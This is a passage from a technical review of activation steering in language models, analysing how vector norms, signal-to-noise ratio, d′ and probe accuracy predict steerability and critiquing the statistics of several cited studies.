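This supports using SNR to judge how accurately a researcher has estimated a direction, but the result is close to what the formula predicts. Under the equal-noise assumption, the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about 1/(1 + *n* × true SNR), so for a fixed sample size a higher SNR always means a smaller error. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) derives an error of the same form for principal directions, those along which data vary most, with few samples and very many dimensions. The artificial activations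 also contain a single true direction by design, so the experiment can't show whether a real trait has one.

### How many examples a stable vector needs

To find out how many pairs were enough, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each behaviour, drew smaller random subsets of those pairs, 25 of each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

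These figures are somewhat inflated because each subset was part of the reference. Even if the pairs were pure noise, the vector from a subset of 100 would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the vector from all 500, and the vector from a subset of 150 about 0.55. The observed values are well above these baselines, so the overlap explains only a small part of them.

They are also much higher than the 0.40 in the table for 100 examples. The likely reason is that Braun's paired inputs differed in only one token, so most of the variation between questions cancelled. The ratio of length to norm lets us check this. If *R* is that ratio, the expected cosine with the true direction is about

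1/√(1 + (*R*² − 1)/*n*)

For *R* = 4, this gives 0.93 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, close to what Braun found. With 10 pairs, it gives 0.88 for *R* = 2 and 0.63 for *R* = 4, which fits Braun's observation that vectors for the more steerable behaviours generally settled faster. Fast convergence is therefore mostly another sign of high directional agreement, and we should not count it as separate evidence for a clean direction.

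A stable vector does not necessarily steer well. Braun tested prompts that put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left out the filled-in answer. With these prompts, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, but no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others. An instruction adds much the same text to every positive example, so some of the agreement may reflect that shared text rather than the behaviour.

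A fairer test of stability is to split the pairs into two halves with no examples in common and compute a vector from each. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the cosine between the vectors is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. A cosine of 0.81 between the two vectors suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true direction. Researchers should keep all responses to a given system prompt in the same half, or both vectors will include effects specific to that prompt.

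#### Shorter vectors that steer better

A falling norm can be a good sign, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to deception, and varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. They report that as the sample grew, the raw activation differences shrank and steering improved. They attribute the shrinkage to regression to the mean.

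They also found that vectors from small samples worked best at low steering coefficients, while vectors from larger samples benefited from higher ones. The noise calculated above may explain this. With a true difference of 4, the vector from 100 examples combines 4 units of the true direction with about 9 units of noise. The vector from 1,000 examples has the same 4 units but only about 3 of noise. At any coefficient, both push the model equally far towards the trait, but the first also pushes it about three times as far in irrelevant directions. A researcher could therefore raise the coefficient further with the second vector before the text deteriorated.

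This evidence is suggestive at best. Bas and Novak plot the effect of sample size for only one persona, a vegan, and don't say how much the differences shrank. What they measured is also unclear, because elsewhere they describe the difference as being between trait scores, not activations. The same ambiguity affects their main finding, that the size of the difference did not predict steering success.

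### Why norms differ between layers, models and traits

The vector's norm scales with the activations, which change in size as each layer adds to the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, notes that the norm depends on depth and architecture, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that it grows with model size. A norm of 5 at layer 10 and a norm of 10 at layer 20 may therefore represent the same relative change. Choosing the layer with the largest norm would then mostly select for large activations.

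Norms also differ between traits at the same layer, so the general size of the activations can't be the only reason they vary. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for traits such as evil, empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B as part of *ORBIT*, a method for steering several traits at once. The ratio between norms reached 2.8 at layer 7, 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. These ratios are far smaller than the orders-of-magnitude differences they warn are possible.

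Different traits also had the longest vector at different layers, so a ranking of traits by norm holds only for the layer it came from. In other models and datasets, Ghasemi and colleagues found larger imbalances among personality traits than among conversational tones such as casual or concise, especially in early layers.

These ratios matter for steering, because adding several unscaled vectors together lets the longest one dominate. They don't show which trait has the cleanest direction, since a longer vector may come from larger differences, better agreement or more noise. Noise can also hide real gaps between traits. If two traits have true differences of 4 and 8, the noise from the 100-example case above would give them norms of 9.9 and 12.1, reducing their ratio from 2 to about 1.2.

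### Dividing by the typical activation norm

A common correction is to divide the vector's norm by the average norm of the activations at the same layer. A vector with a norm of 5 has a relative norm of 25% if the average activation norm is 20, but only 2.5% if the average is 200. Like *d*′, the relative norm does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, so it is better than the raw norm for comparing layers or models.

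Researchers mainly use this correction to set steering strength. Raj rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours studied to the same length within each layer, then reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the average activation norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets the strength separately for each token, as a fraction of that token's own activation norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that activation norms are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. The choice of method therefore matters more in Gemma, where a single average is a poor guide to individual tokens.

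The definition of "typical" also varies. Raj averages the lengths of the activations. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) averages the activations first and takes the length of the result. This length is never larger than the average of the lengths and can be much smaller, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel. Relative norms that use different definitions are not comparable.

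The relative norm is still a poor measure of how well the classes separate. Adding the same large constant vector to every activation makes the activations longer, so the relative norm falls, but the trait direction, *d*′ and SNR stay the same. Sampling noise also makes an estimate from few examples too long, and dividing by the activation norm leaves it too long by the same factor.

Raj and *Understanding Reasoning* rescale the vector itself before steering. Every vector at a given layer then has the same length, however closely its pairs agreed, so the norm can no longer be used to judge the direction. Anyone who plans to use the norm this way should record it before rescaling, along with the number of examples, the average length of the pair differences and the average activation norm at that layer.

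## What probe accuracy shows

Contrast and the vector norm both describe the difference of means, while probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier labels examples using its own direction. Probe accuracy can be high for a trait whose contrast is low, and researchers may take this as evidence that the model represents the trait linearly. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on which examples they use to score the probe.

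### How to fit and score a probe

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fit probes in order to steer with their weight vectors. They first standardise the activations by subtracting the training mean of each dimension and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that dimensions with large values do not dominate. They then choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

mean[log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)))] + (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖²

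where *x* is a standardised activation and *y* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term gets smaller as the probe assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels. The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and *λ* sets its strength.

Without the penalty, there may be no best solution. Suppose the only examples are a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1. With *b* = 0, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.73 when *w* = 1 and 0.993 when *w* = 5, and increasing *w* further always raises the probability. Whenever a linear boundary separates the classes completely, the fit can always be improved by making the weights larger, so the length of *w* depends on when the software stops.

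A probe's accuracy is the share of activations it labels correctly. It labels an activation positive if *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. Accuracy also depends on the balance of the classes. If filtering leaves 160 positive and 40 negative responses, a classifier that labels everything positive is 80% accurate.

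### Why perfect training accuracy says little

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible ways to label a set of points a linear boundary can separate. His result applies to points in general position, which roughly means that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line. For *n* such points in *d* dimensions, and a classifier with a constant term, the number of separable labellings is

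2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1. If *n* is at most *d* + 1, the sum comes to 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling.

A trait dataset with 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions is far below this limit, so a probe can fit any labelling of it. A correct label only requires *w*·*a* + *b* to have the right sign, but we can even require it to equal exactly +1 for every positive activation and −1 for every negative one. This gives 200 equations with 4,097 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. A probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on labels from coin flips, so we learn almost nothing about the trait when a probe reaches it on the trait labels.

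In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The share falls from more than 99.999% at 7,800 points to less than 0.001% at 8,600. Most trait datasets have far fewer examples than this.

Real activations can break the assumption of general position, most obviously when some are exact copies of others. A system prompt comes before the question, so the activation at the prompt's last token is the same for every question. Ten system prompts give only ten distinct activations, however many questions the researcher asks. A probe can't separate random labels that differ between copies of the same activation, but it can still easily separate the trait labels, because all copies have the same trait label.

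Linear classifiers can often separate the training examples perfectly. Gao and colleagues fitted them to the training examples of six datasets at each of 28 layers, and 152 of the 168 classifiers made no training errors. The fitting procedure did not always converge, so some of the other 16 cases may be separable too. On one dataset, Common, classifiers made no training errors at 24 of the 28 layers. But in the main experiment, on seven models, their tuned probe labelled only 73% to 76% of Common's test examples correctly at each model's best layer.

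Training accuracy below 100% is not much more informative than accuracy of 100%. If the ridge penalty is strong or the fitting software stops too early, a probe can misclassify training examples that a linear boundary could separate.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might do well because it has memorised its training data, not because of anything in the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) provides the classic remedy, which is to compare the real task with a control task whose labels are random but consistent. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, for example, the control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only do well on the control task by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task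 minus its accuracy on the control task.

To train a control probe, we could assign each question a random label, fit the probe to responses under some system prompts, and test it on responses to the same questions under others. Selectivity is the trait probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. If the trait probe is 95% accurate and the control probe 60%, selectivity is 35 percentage points. If the control probe reaches 90%, selectivity is only 5 points, and the control probe can evidently recognise individual questions. That doesn't prove the trait probe relies on recognising them. If every question has both a positive and a negative response, recognising the question doesn't help predict the trait label.

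Selectivity, like accuracy, has to be measured on test data. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the trait probe and the control probe both reach 100% accuracy on their training data, so selectivity on the training data is zero for every trait.

### Testing on held-out data

The usual test is to fit the probe to some of the examples and score it on the rest. A random split is often not strict enough for trait data. Karny and colleagues, for instance, used a procedure that produces 400 responses from 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts. A random split would put responses to the same system prompt in both the training and test sets. Each prompt produces examples of only one class, so a probe could label the test responses from traces of the ten prompts, without detecting any general sign of the trait.

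Sharing questions between the training and test sets can also make test accuracy misleadingly low. If a question's positive response is in the training set and its negative response is in the test set, the probe may label the negative response positive because both responses are about the same topic.

We can avoid both problems by holding out whole questions and whole prompt pairs. Suppose we fit the probe to 30 questions under four prompt pairs, which gives 240 responses, and test it on the other 10 questions under the fifth pair, which gives 20. We leave out the remaining 140 responses because each shares either a question or a prompt with the test set. Repeating this with different questions and prompt pairs held out eventually tests the probe on all 400 responses.

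A probe that is accurate on held-out prompts of the same kind may still fail on a different template. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour varied widely with the kind of prompt. Testing the probe on a different kind of prompt, such as one with worked examples instead of an instruction, would show whether its accuracy depends on the template.

#### What 20 correct out of 20 shows

Strict splits leave few test examples, so even a perfect score leaves the probe's true accuracy uncertain. If that accuracy is *p*, the chance that the probe labels 20 independent examples correctly is *p*²⁰. This is about 2.5% when *p* is 0.83, so a 95% confidence interval for 20 correct out of 20 runs from about 83% to 100%. A single mistake reduces the lower bound to about 75%. The probe would have to label 72 examples without a mistake to raise the lower bound to 95%, and 367 to raise it to 99%.

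These intervals assume independent examples. Twenty responses under one held-out prompt pair share the same two system prompts, so the interval describes new questions under that pair. It doesn't measure how much accuracy varies from one prompt pair to another.

#### Choosing the layer

Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy tends to overstate how accurate the probe is. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer of a 28-layer model, and we test each layer on 20 examples. If the layers made independent errors, the chance that at least one would get 19 or 20 examples right would be about 87%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but we still shouldn't report the best layer's score as if we had tested only that layer.

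The solution is to make such choices on a third set of examples, the validation set. Gao and colleagues use 60% of their examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They try 100 penalty strengths, choose the one with the highest validation accuracy, refit the probe to the training and validation examples together, and then test it. But they choose the best layer by test accuracy, so the accuracies they report for it are somewhat optimistic.

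#### When held-out accuracy is too low

Held-out accuracy can also understate how well a linear boundary could separate the classes, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the direction. In the earlier calculation, with a true difference of 4 and equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, the true direction would give an accuracy of 98%. With the same trait, the difference of means would give only 79% on held-out data if estimated from 100 examples per class, and 95% if estimated from 1,000.

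Gao and colleagues derived a formula for a similar effect in ridge probes, in which accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. They then varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predictions based on the formula ranked the resulting accuracies well, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. This figure slightly overstates how well the theory predicts accuracy, because they report the penalty strength that gave the highest correlation in each case. Even so, a researcher who gets a low held-out accuracy should check whether adding training examples still raises it.

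### Why the best separator can differ from the difference of means

High held-out accuracy from a linear probe shows that some direction separates the classes, but that direction may not be the difference between the class means, *m*₊ − *m*₋. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best separating direction is the one from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), Σ⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋). LDA gives less weight to noisy dimensions and uses correlations between dimensions to cancel noise.

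Suppose the mean negative activation is (0, 0) and the mean positive activation is (8, 0). Within each class, both dimensions have a variance of 17 and their covariance is 15, perhaps because both rise with the length of the response. The difference of means is (8, 0), which ignores the second dimension. The formula gives

Σ⁻¹(8, 0) = (17/8, −15/8)

so LDA gives the second dimension almost as much weight as the first, even though the classes have the same average there. Subtracting the second dimension removes most of the variation that the two have in common.

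| | Difference of means | LDA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.75, −0.66) |
| Contrast | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| *d*′ | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Best accuracy with one cut-off | 83% | 98% |

The LDA direction is better for monitoring but could be worse for steering. Moving the average negative activation along the difference of means takes it to (8, 0), the centre of the positive class. Moving it along the LDA direction until the first coordinate reaches 8 takes it to about (8, −7). Allowing for the correlation, only about 1 in 750 positive activations would be that far from the centre, so the model might react unpredictably.

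#### Separating and translating directions

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, define these two kinds of direction for pairs of activations. A separating direction is perpendicular to a boundary that has the two activations of every pair on opposite sides. A translating direction *t* is the direction from one activation in each pair to the other, so that *x*ᵢ⁺ = *x*ᵢ⁻ + *α*ᵢ*t* for some number *α*ᵢ. The two coincide if the other features that vary in the data are perpendicular to *t*, but they can differ if one of those features is diagonal to it, as length is in the example above. Probe accuracy evaluates the separating direction, while steering relies on the translating one.

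Schouten and Bloem tried to find the separating and translating directions without labels. For the separating direction, they added the two activations in each pair and looked for the direction in which these sums varied least, relative to the activations themselves. For the translating direction, they subtracted one activation from the other and looked for the direction in which the differences varied most. But the variances of the sums and the differences contain the same cross-terms with opposite signs. The two searches therefore return the same directions in reverse order, so the method always gives the same separating and translating direction. Schouten and Bloem acknowledge this and leave finding a method that can distinguish the two to future work.

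The method provides a useful check on the pairs by giving each direction an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main feature. In Llama-2-7b, this was the case for a set of Amazon reviews, but not for COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects. The top direction for COPA labelled only 53% of answers correctly because it tracked their sentiment instead of their truth, but the second direction reached 70%. Low accuracy along one candidate direction therefore doesn't show that the feature has no linear direction.

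### Accurate probes with unstable directions

Two probes can have the same accuracy and very different weight vectors, because in thousands of dimensions many boundaries separate the same examples. Gao and colleagues measured how much a probe's direction varied by randomly dropping 20% of the examples, refitting the probe, repeating this 20 times, and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions. They compared their ridge probe with xRFM, which is more elaborate, and with GCS, which estimates a distribution of directions instead of a single one.

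| Method | Average best-layer accuracy | Average stability across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe | 87.4% | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| xRFM | 87.1% | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| GCS | 85.4% | 0.93 to 0.99 |

A probe's accuracy does not show how stable its direction is. The ridge probe and xRFM were almost equally accurate, but the directions from xRFM changed much more when some of the examples were missing. GCS was the least accurate and the most stable. The accuracies are averages over 42 combinations of model and dataset, and the stability ranges cover six of those combinations.

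The stability scores are inflated because any two of the reduced datasets share about 80% of their examples. Even a difference of means computed from pure noise would score about 0.8. The baseline for a fitted probe may be different, but a score of 0.8 is not strong evidence of a stable direction.

The ridge penalty partly determines which direction a probe finds. As *λ* becomes very large, the weights shrink towards zero and the solution approaches

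*w* ≈ (*p*₊*p*₋/*λ*)(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples and the means are those of the standardised activations. A heavily penalised probe therefore points along the difference of means in standardised units. Converting it back to the original units divides each entry of the original difference of means by that dimension's variance, which is close to what LDA would do if it ignored correlations. With a very small *λ* and separable classes, the probe instead approaches the boundary with the widest gap between them. Two researchers who both report "the probe direction" may thus mean different vectors if they used different penalties.

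### Braun's projections onto fitted classifiers

When a behaviour's positive and negative examples overlapped heavily along the difference of means, they barely overlapped along the LDA and probe directions that Braun fitted to the same activations. The examples of one weakly steerable behaviour separated fully along the LDA direction, and even those of the nine least steerable behaviours showed no meaningful overlap along the probe direction.

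Cover's result predicts full separation even for random labels, because 1,000 activations is far below the limit of 4,097 for 4,096 dimensions. The result depends only on the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, not on how much they vary in each. A classifier can therefore separate its training examples by combining thousands of dimensions with tiny variations, which barely affect the difference of means. So full separation doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours linearly or that the difference of means misses the right direction.

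Braun's plots show that the classes for the nine least steerable behaviours overlapped along the LDA direction. This is surprising because, with 1,000 activations in general position, there is always a direction along which all the positive activations project to one point and all the negative ones to another. The variance within each class is zero along that direction, so *d*′ is infinite. Some LDA programs discard directions with no within-class variance to avoid dividing by zero, and they would discard this one too. The overlap may therefore come from the software rather than the behaviours.

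Braun also shows that adding the steering vector to the negative activations lines them up with the positive ones along both fitted directions. But the averages would line up along any direction *w*, because adding *v* = *m*₊ − *m*₋ to every negative activation raises their mean projection onto *w* by *v*·*w*, which is the original gap between the two classes' mean projections. The alignment of the averages therefore does not support either classifier's direction.

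The probe results may still contain some information about the behaviours, because less steerable behaviours tended to have a lower *d*′ along the probe direction, and a real difference between the classes can widen the gap beyond what overfitting produces. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher could fit each classifier to half of the questions and project the activations from the other half. If the classes still separated along the classifier's direction but overlapped along the difference of means, the behaviour would have a linear direction that the difference of means misses, as in the two-dimensional example. If the classes overlapped along both, overfitting would explain most of the separation in Braun's plots, although a larger sample might still reveal a direction that 250 pairs are too few to show.

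## How well the scores predict steering

All the scores described so far come from unaltered activations. To test whether they predict steering, researchers calculate them for many behaviours, steer the model towards each one, and check whether steering has a stronger effect on behaviours with higher scores. Braun found a clear link between separation and steering, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai, but Bas and Novak found none.

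### Measuring steerability

The studies that found a link used multiple-choice questions in which one of two answers matches the behaviour. For a question *x*, the gap between the two answers' logits is

*m*(*x*) = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

When the gap is zero, the model gives both answers the same probability. Each increase of 1 in the gap multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7.

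To measure steerability, researchers add *λv* to the activations, where *v* is the trait direction and *λ* is the steering strength. They average the gap over all test questions at several values of *λ* and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line is the steerability. For example, if the average gap is −4, −1 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 3.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee that the model will usually give the matching answer. For example, raising the gap from −5 to −3 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about seven, but its probability, counting only the two options, rises from 0.7% to only 4.7%.

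The average can also hide opposite effects on different questions. A question is anti-steerable if adding the vector lowers its gap, which makes the matching answer less likely. If the effects on individual questions are normally distributed with mean *M* and standard deviation *s*, the share of anti-steerable questions is Φ(−*M*/*s*). For example, if the average effect is half a standard deviation, about 31% of questions are anti-steerable.

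### Behaviours that resist steering

Tan and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat from the same collection of questions that Braun later used. Some behaviours responded strongly to steering, while others were hard to steer at every layer and strength. Even within one behaviour, the effect varied widely between questions, and many questions were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

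Part of this variation came from the models' bias towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced. But behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that steerability depends largely on the behaviour and the questions that define it. If so, the activations for those questions might predict which behaviours will be hard to steer.

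Tan and colleagues also found that steering had less effect when they added new instructions to the test prompts. Steerability, like separation, is therefore specific to the kind of prompt tested.

### Separation and agreement across 36 behaviours

Braun tested whether *d*′ and directional agreement could identify the resistant behaviours. Behaviours with higher scores had larger average steering effects, higher steerability ranks and fewer anti-steerable questions. The ranks only order the behaviours by slope, so they add little to the result for average effects.

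All of these rank correlations were statistically significant, but with 36 behaviours a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance, so significance alone doesn't show that the scores predict steering well. Plots by Braun and colleagues suggest that the link between the scores and steerability is stronger than this minimum. The positive and negative activations were well separated along the difference of means for the nine most steerable behaviours, but overlapped for the nine least steerable.

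The behaviours differed enough for a good predictor to be useful. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. If the effects were normally distributed, the average effect would be about 1.9 standard deviations for a behaviour at 3% and zero for one at 50%.

For the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 across the seven kinds of prompt Braun used to build the vector. Effects of this size multiply the odds of the matching answer by about 8 to 23. For the six least steerable behaviours, around half of the questions were anti-steerable, and some kinds of prompt gave a negative average effect.

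Directional agreement didn't predict which kind of prompt would produce the best steering. Instructions and worked examples raised agreement without improving steering, so a researcher who rewrites prompts until agreement rises may not get better steering.

The choice of prompt also made little difference to which behaviours were steerable. For many pairs of prompt types, the steering effects across behaviours correlated above 0.8, even though the vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Braun attributes this to some behaviours having a non-linear representation, which each kind of prompt approximates differently.

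Another possible explanation is that some question sets are more varied than others. If the questions in a set are near-paraphrases, their activation differences will be similar, and a vector that changes one answer will probably change the others too. In a more varied set, the activation differences would agree less and steering would change the answers less consistently, even if the model represented the trait just as clearly. Comparing narrow and broad question sets for the same trait would test this.

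### Signal-to-noise ratio across six models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. The 26 personality and attitude datasets came from the same collection as Braun's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

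For each dataset, half of the questions were used to compute the vector and the separation scores, and the other half were used to measure steerability. This was done at many layers, and each combination of dataset and layer was treated as one data point.

Across all six models, SNR had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability. If both quantities were normally distributed, then for two randomly chosen data points, the one with the higher SNR would also be more steerable about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

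The table compares SNR with the other measures tested. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences fill. The first two columns of figures give the range over the six models. The last two give the rank correlation for all the models combined, after removing average differences between layers or between datasets.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, adjusted for layer | Rank correlation, adjusted for dataset |
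|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but the evidence for preferring it to directional agreement is mixed. SNR had the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. They did not test *d*′, which can rank traits differently from SNR.

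The uncertainty is also greater than reported. The lowest Pearson correlation for SNR, 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B, has a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74. But neighbouring layers give similar results for the same dataset, so the data points are not independent. If each of the 38 datasets counted as one independent data point, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83.

The link was also less consistent for the persona datasets, which are the closest to behavioural traits. Across models, the Pearson correlation for SNR ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 on these datasets and from 0.77 to 0.90 on the safety datasets. The safety questions test whether a model can recognise the safe answer, not how it tends to behave.

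#### Comparing traits and choosing layers

Adjusting for layer leaves only the differences between datasets at the same layer. SNR still predicts steering well in this comparison, which is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know which of several traits will be easiest to steer.

Adjusting for dataset leaves only the differences between layers, which matter when choosing which layer to steer for a given trait. SNR was less useful for making that choice, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.70 in individual models.

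*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a direction that separated prompts at some layers without steering the model there. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a direction for refusal separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones with 65% to 88% accuracy at layers 0 to 2. But subtracting it at those layers made the model no more likely to comply, and sometimes less likely. At layers 8 to 15, both separation and steering were strong. Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, which may be enough to separate them in the earliest layers.

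#### Crowded directions

None of the measures in the table directly compares the trait direction with the other directions the model uses. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests this comparison could matter. It covers features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a large set of directions. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the more closely a feature resembled another feature, the less steerable it tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.49.

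These features are not trait vectors, so the result may not apply to trait vectors. If it does, a trait could have a high SNR but still steer poorly because its direction is close to several others. SNR would probably not be a useful test for this problem, because in Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data it was almost unrelated to the overlap between directions.

### How vector length can inflate the correlation

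As noted earlier, Braun steered with unscaled vectors, so behaviours with longer vectors received a larger push. Bhattarai and Alhanai did the same. For small pushes, the effect on the slope is approximately

steerability = *g*‖*v*‖

where *g* is the average change in the logit gap for each unit of distance along the trait direction. If *g* is 0.5 for two vectors with norms of 8 and 4, their steerabilities are 4 and 2, even though the model responds equally to a push of the same size.

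*d*′, SNR and directional agreement also tend to rise with the vector's norm. A longer vector can therefore raise both the score and the measured steerability, which by itself produces some correlation between them.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the norm, the total variance and *g* (the model's response to a push of a given size) vary independently across traits, and that their logarithms have equal variance. SNR is then unrelated to *g*, but the logarithms of SNR and steerability still have a correlation of 2/√10, or about 0.63. A similar calculation for *d*′ gives 0.5. Real traits may not fit these assumptions, so the calculation shows only that the inflation could be substantial.

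#### Evidence on the role of length

Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated steerability with the squared norm alone, using the persona datasets:

| Model | Squared norm | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

These are Pearson correlations. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the squared norm predicted steerability fairly well, and in the smaller Qwen model it did better than SNR. We would expect this if vector length inflated the results, although longer vectors may also be better.

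In the Llama models, the squared norm had almost no linear relationship with steerability, so vector length alone can't explain why SNR predicted steerability well. The rank correlations were higher, at 0.49 and 0.44, which suggests that a few very long vectors may have lowered the Pearson correlations. These vectors may come from late layers, where activations are larger and vectors tend to be longer.

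Braun's results for anti-steerable questions are harder to attribute to vector length. For small pushes, lengthening a vector increases the size of its effect on each question but doesn't change the sign, so the share of anti-steerable questions should stay about the same. But that share fell as *d*′ and directional agreement rose, which is better evidence that these scores reflect the quality of the direction.

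Using unscaled vectors is reasonable for some purposes, because a strength of 1 then moves the average negative activation exactly to the average positive one. The slope therefore measures how much the answers change over the distance that normally separates the two classes. This is less useful to a researcher who adjusts the strength for each trait, because a higher strength can make up for a short vector. Dividing each slope by its vector's norm and repeating the correlations would show whether the scores still predict steering in that case.

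### Probe accuracy as a predictor

Neither study tested whether probe training accuracy predicts steerability. It probably doesn't, because accuracy reaches 100% for almost every trait and so can't show which one will steer best.

Held-out accuracy varies more, but a direction that classifies well may still steer poorly. *The Steerable Self* compared several ways of steering the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in small Llama models. Activation addition raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer, and it strengthened or weakened traits more consistently than the other methods, including steering with a probe. This fits the earlier distinction between a direction that separates two classes and one that leads from one class to the other.

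### The study that found no link

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they combined five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions and computed a difference of means at layer 15. They then steered the model with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the model's free-text answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

Across 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a Pearson correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score after steering (*p* = 0.756) and a rank correlation of −0.122 (*p* = 0.397). The 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong positive link between these two measures, but not a weak one.

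#### What they measured as separation

Bas and Novak describe their separation score in some places as a difference between activations and in others as a difference between trait scores. The vector diagnostics they say they recorded are trait scores, which supports the second description.

Their regression also suggests that separation is a difference in judged scores rather than a distance between activations. The slope of a regression line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the predictor's. Their slope was −0.055 and their correlation −0.045, so the standard deviation of the trait scores after steering was about 1.2 times that of the separation scores. Standard deviations this similar are natural if both scores come from a judge's 0-to-100 scale, but would be a coincidence if separation were a distance between activations.

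On that reading, Bas and Novak found that behaviours with a clearer difference between their positive and negative examples did not score higher after steering. This is useful when preparing examples, but it doesn't conflict with the results for *d*′ or SNR, because the separation score was not calculated from activations.

If the score did come from activations, it was probably the raw contrast, which equals the vector norm and ignores the spread within each class. The conflict would still be small, because Bhattarai and Alhanai found a Pearson correlation of −0.03 between the squared norm and steerability in the same model, close to Bas and Novak's −0.045.

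#### Why free text may give a different result

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Bas and Novak used only layer 15, but Braun also used a single layer and found a link. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that both SNR and directional agreement correlated most strongly with steerability at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

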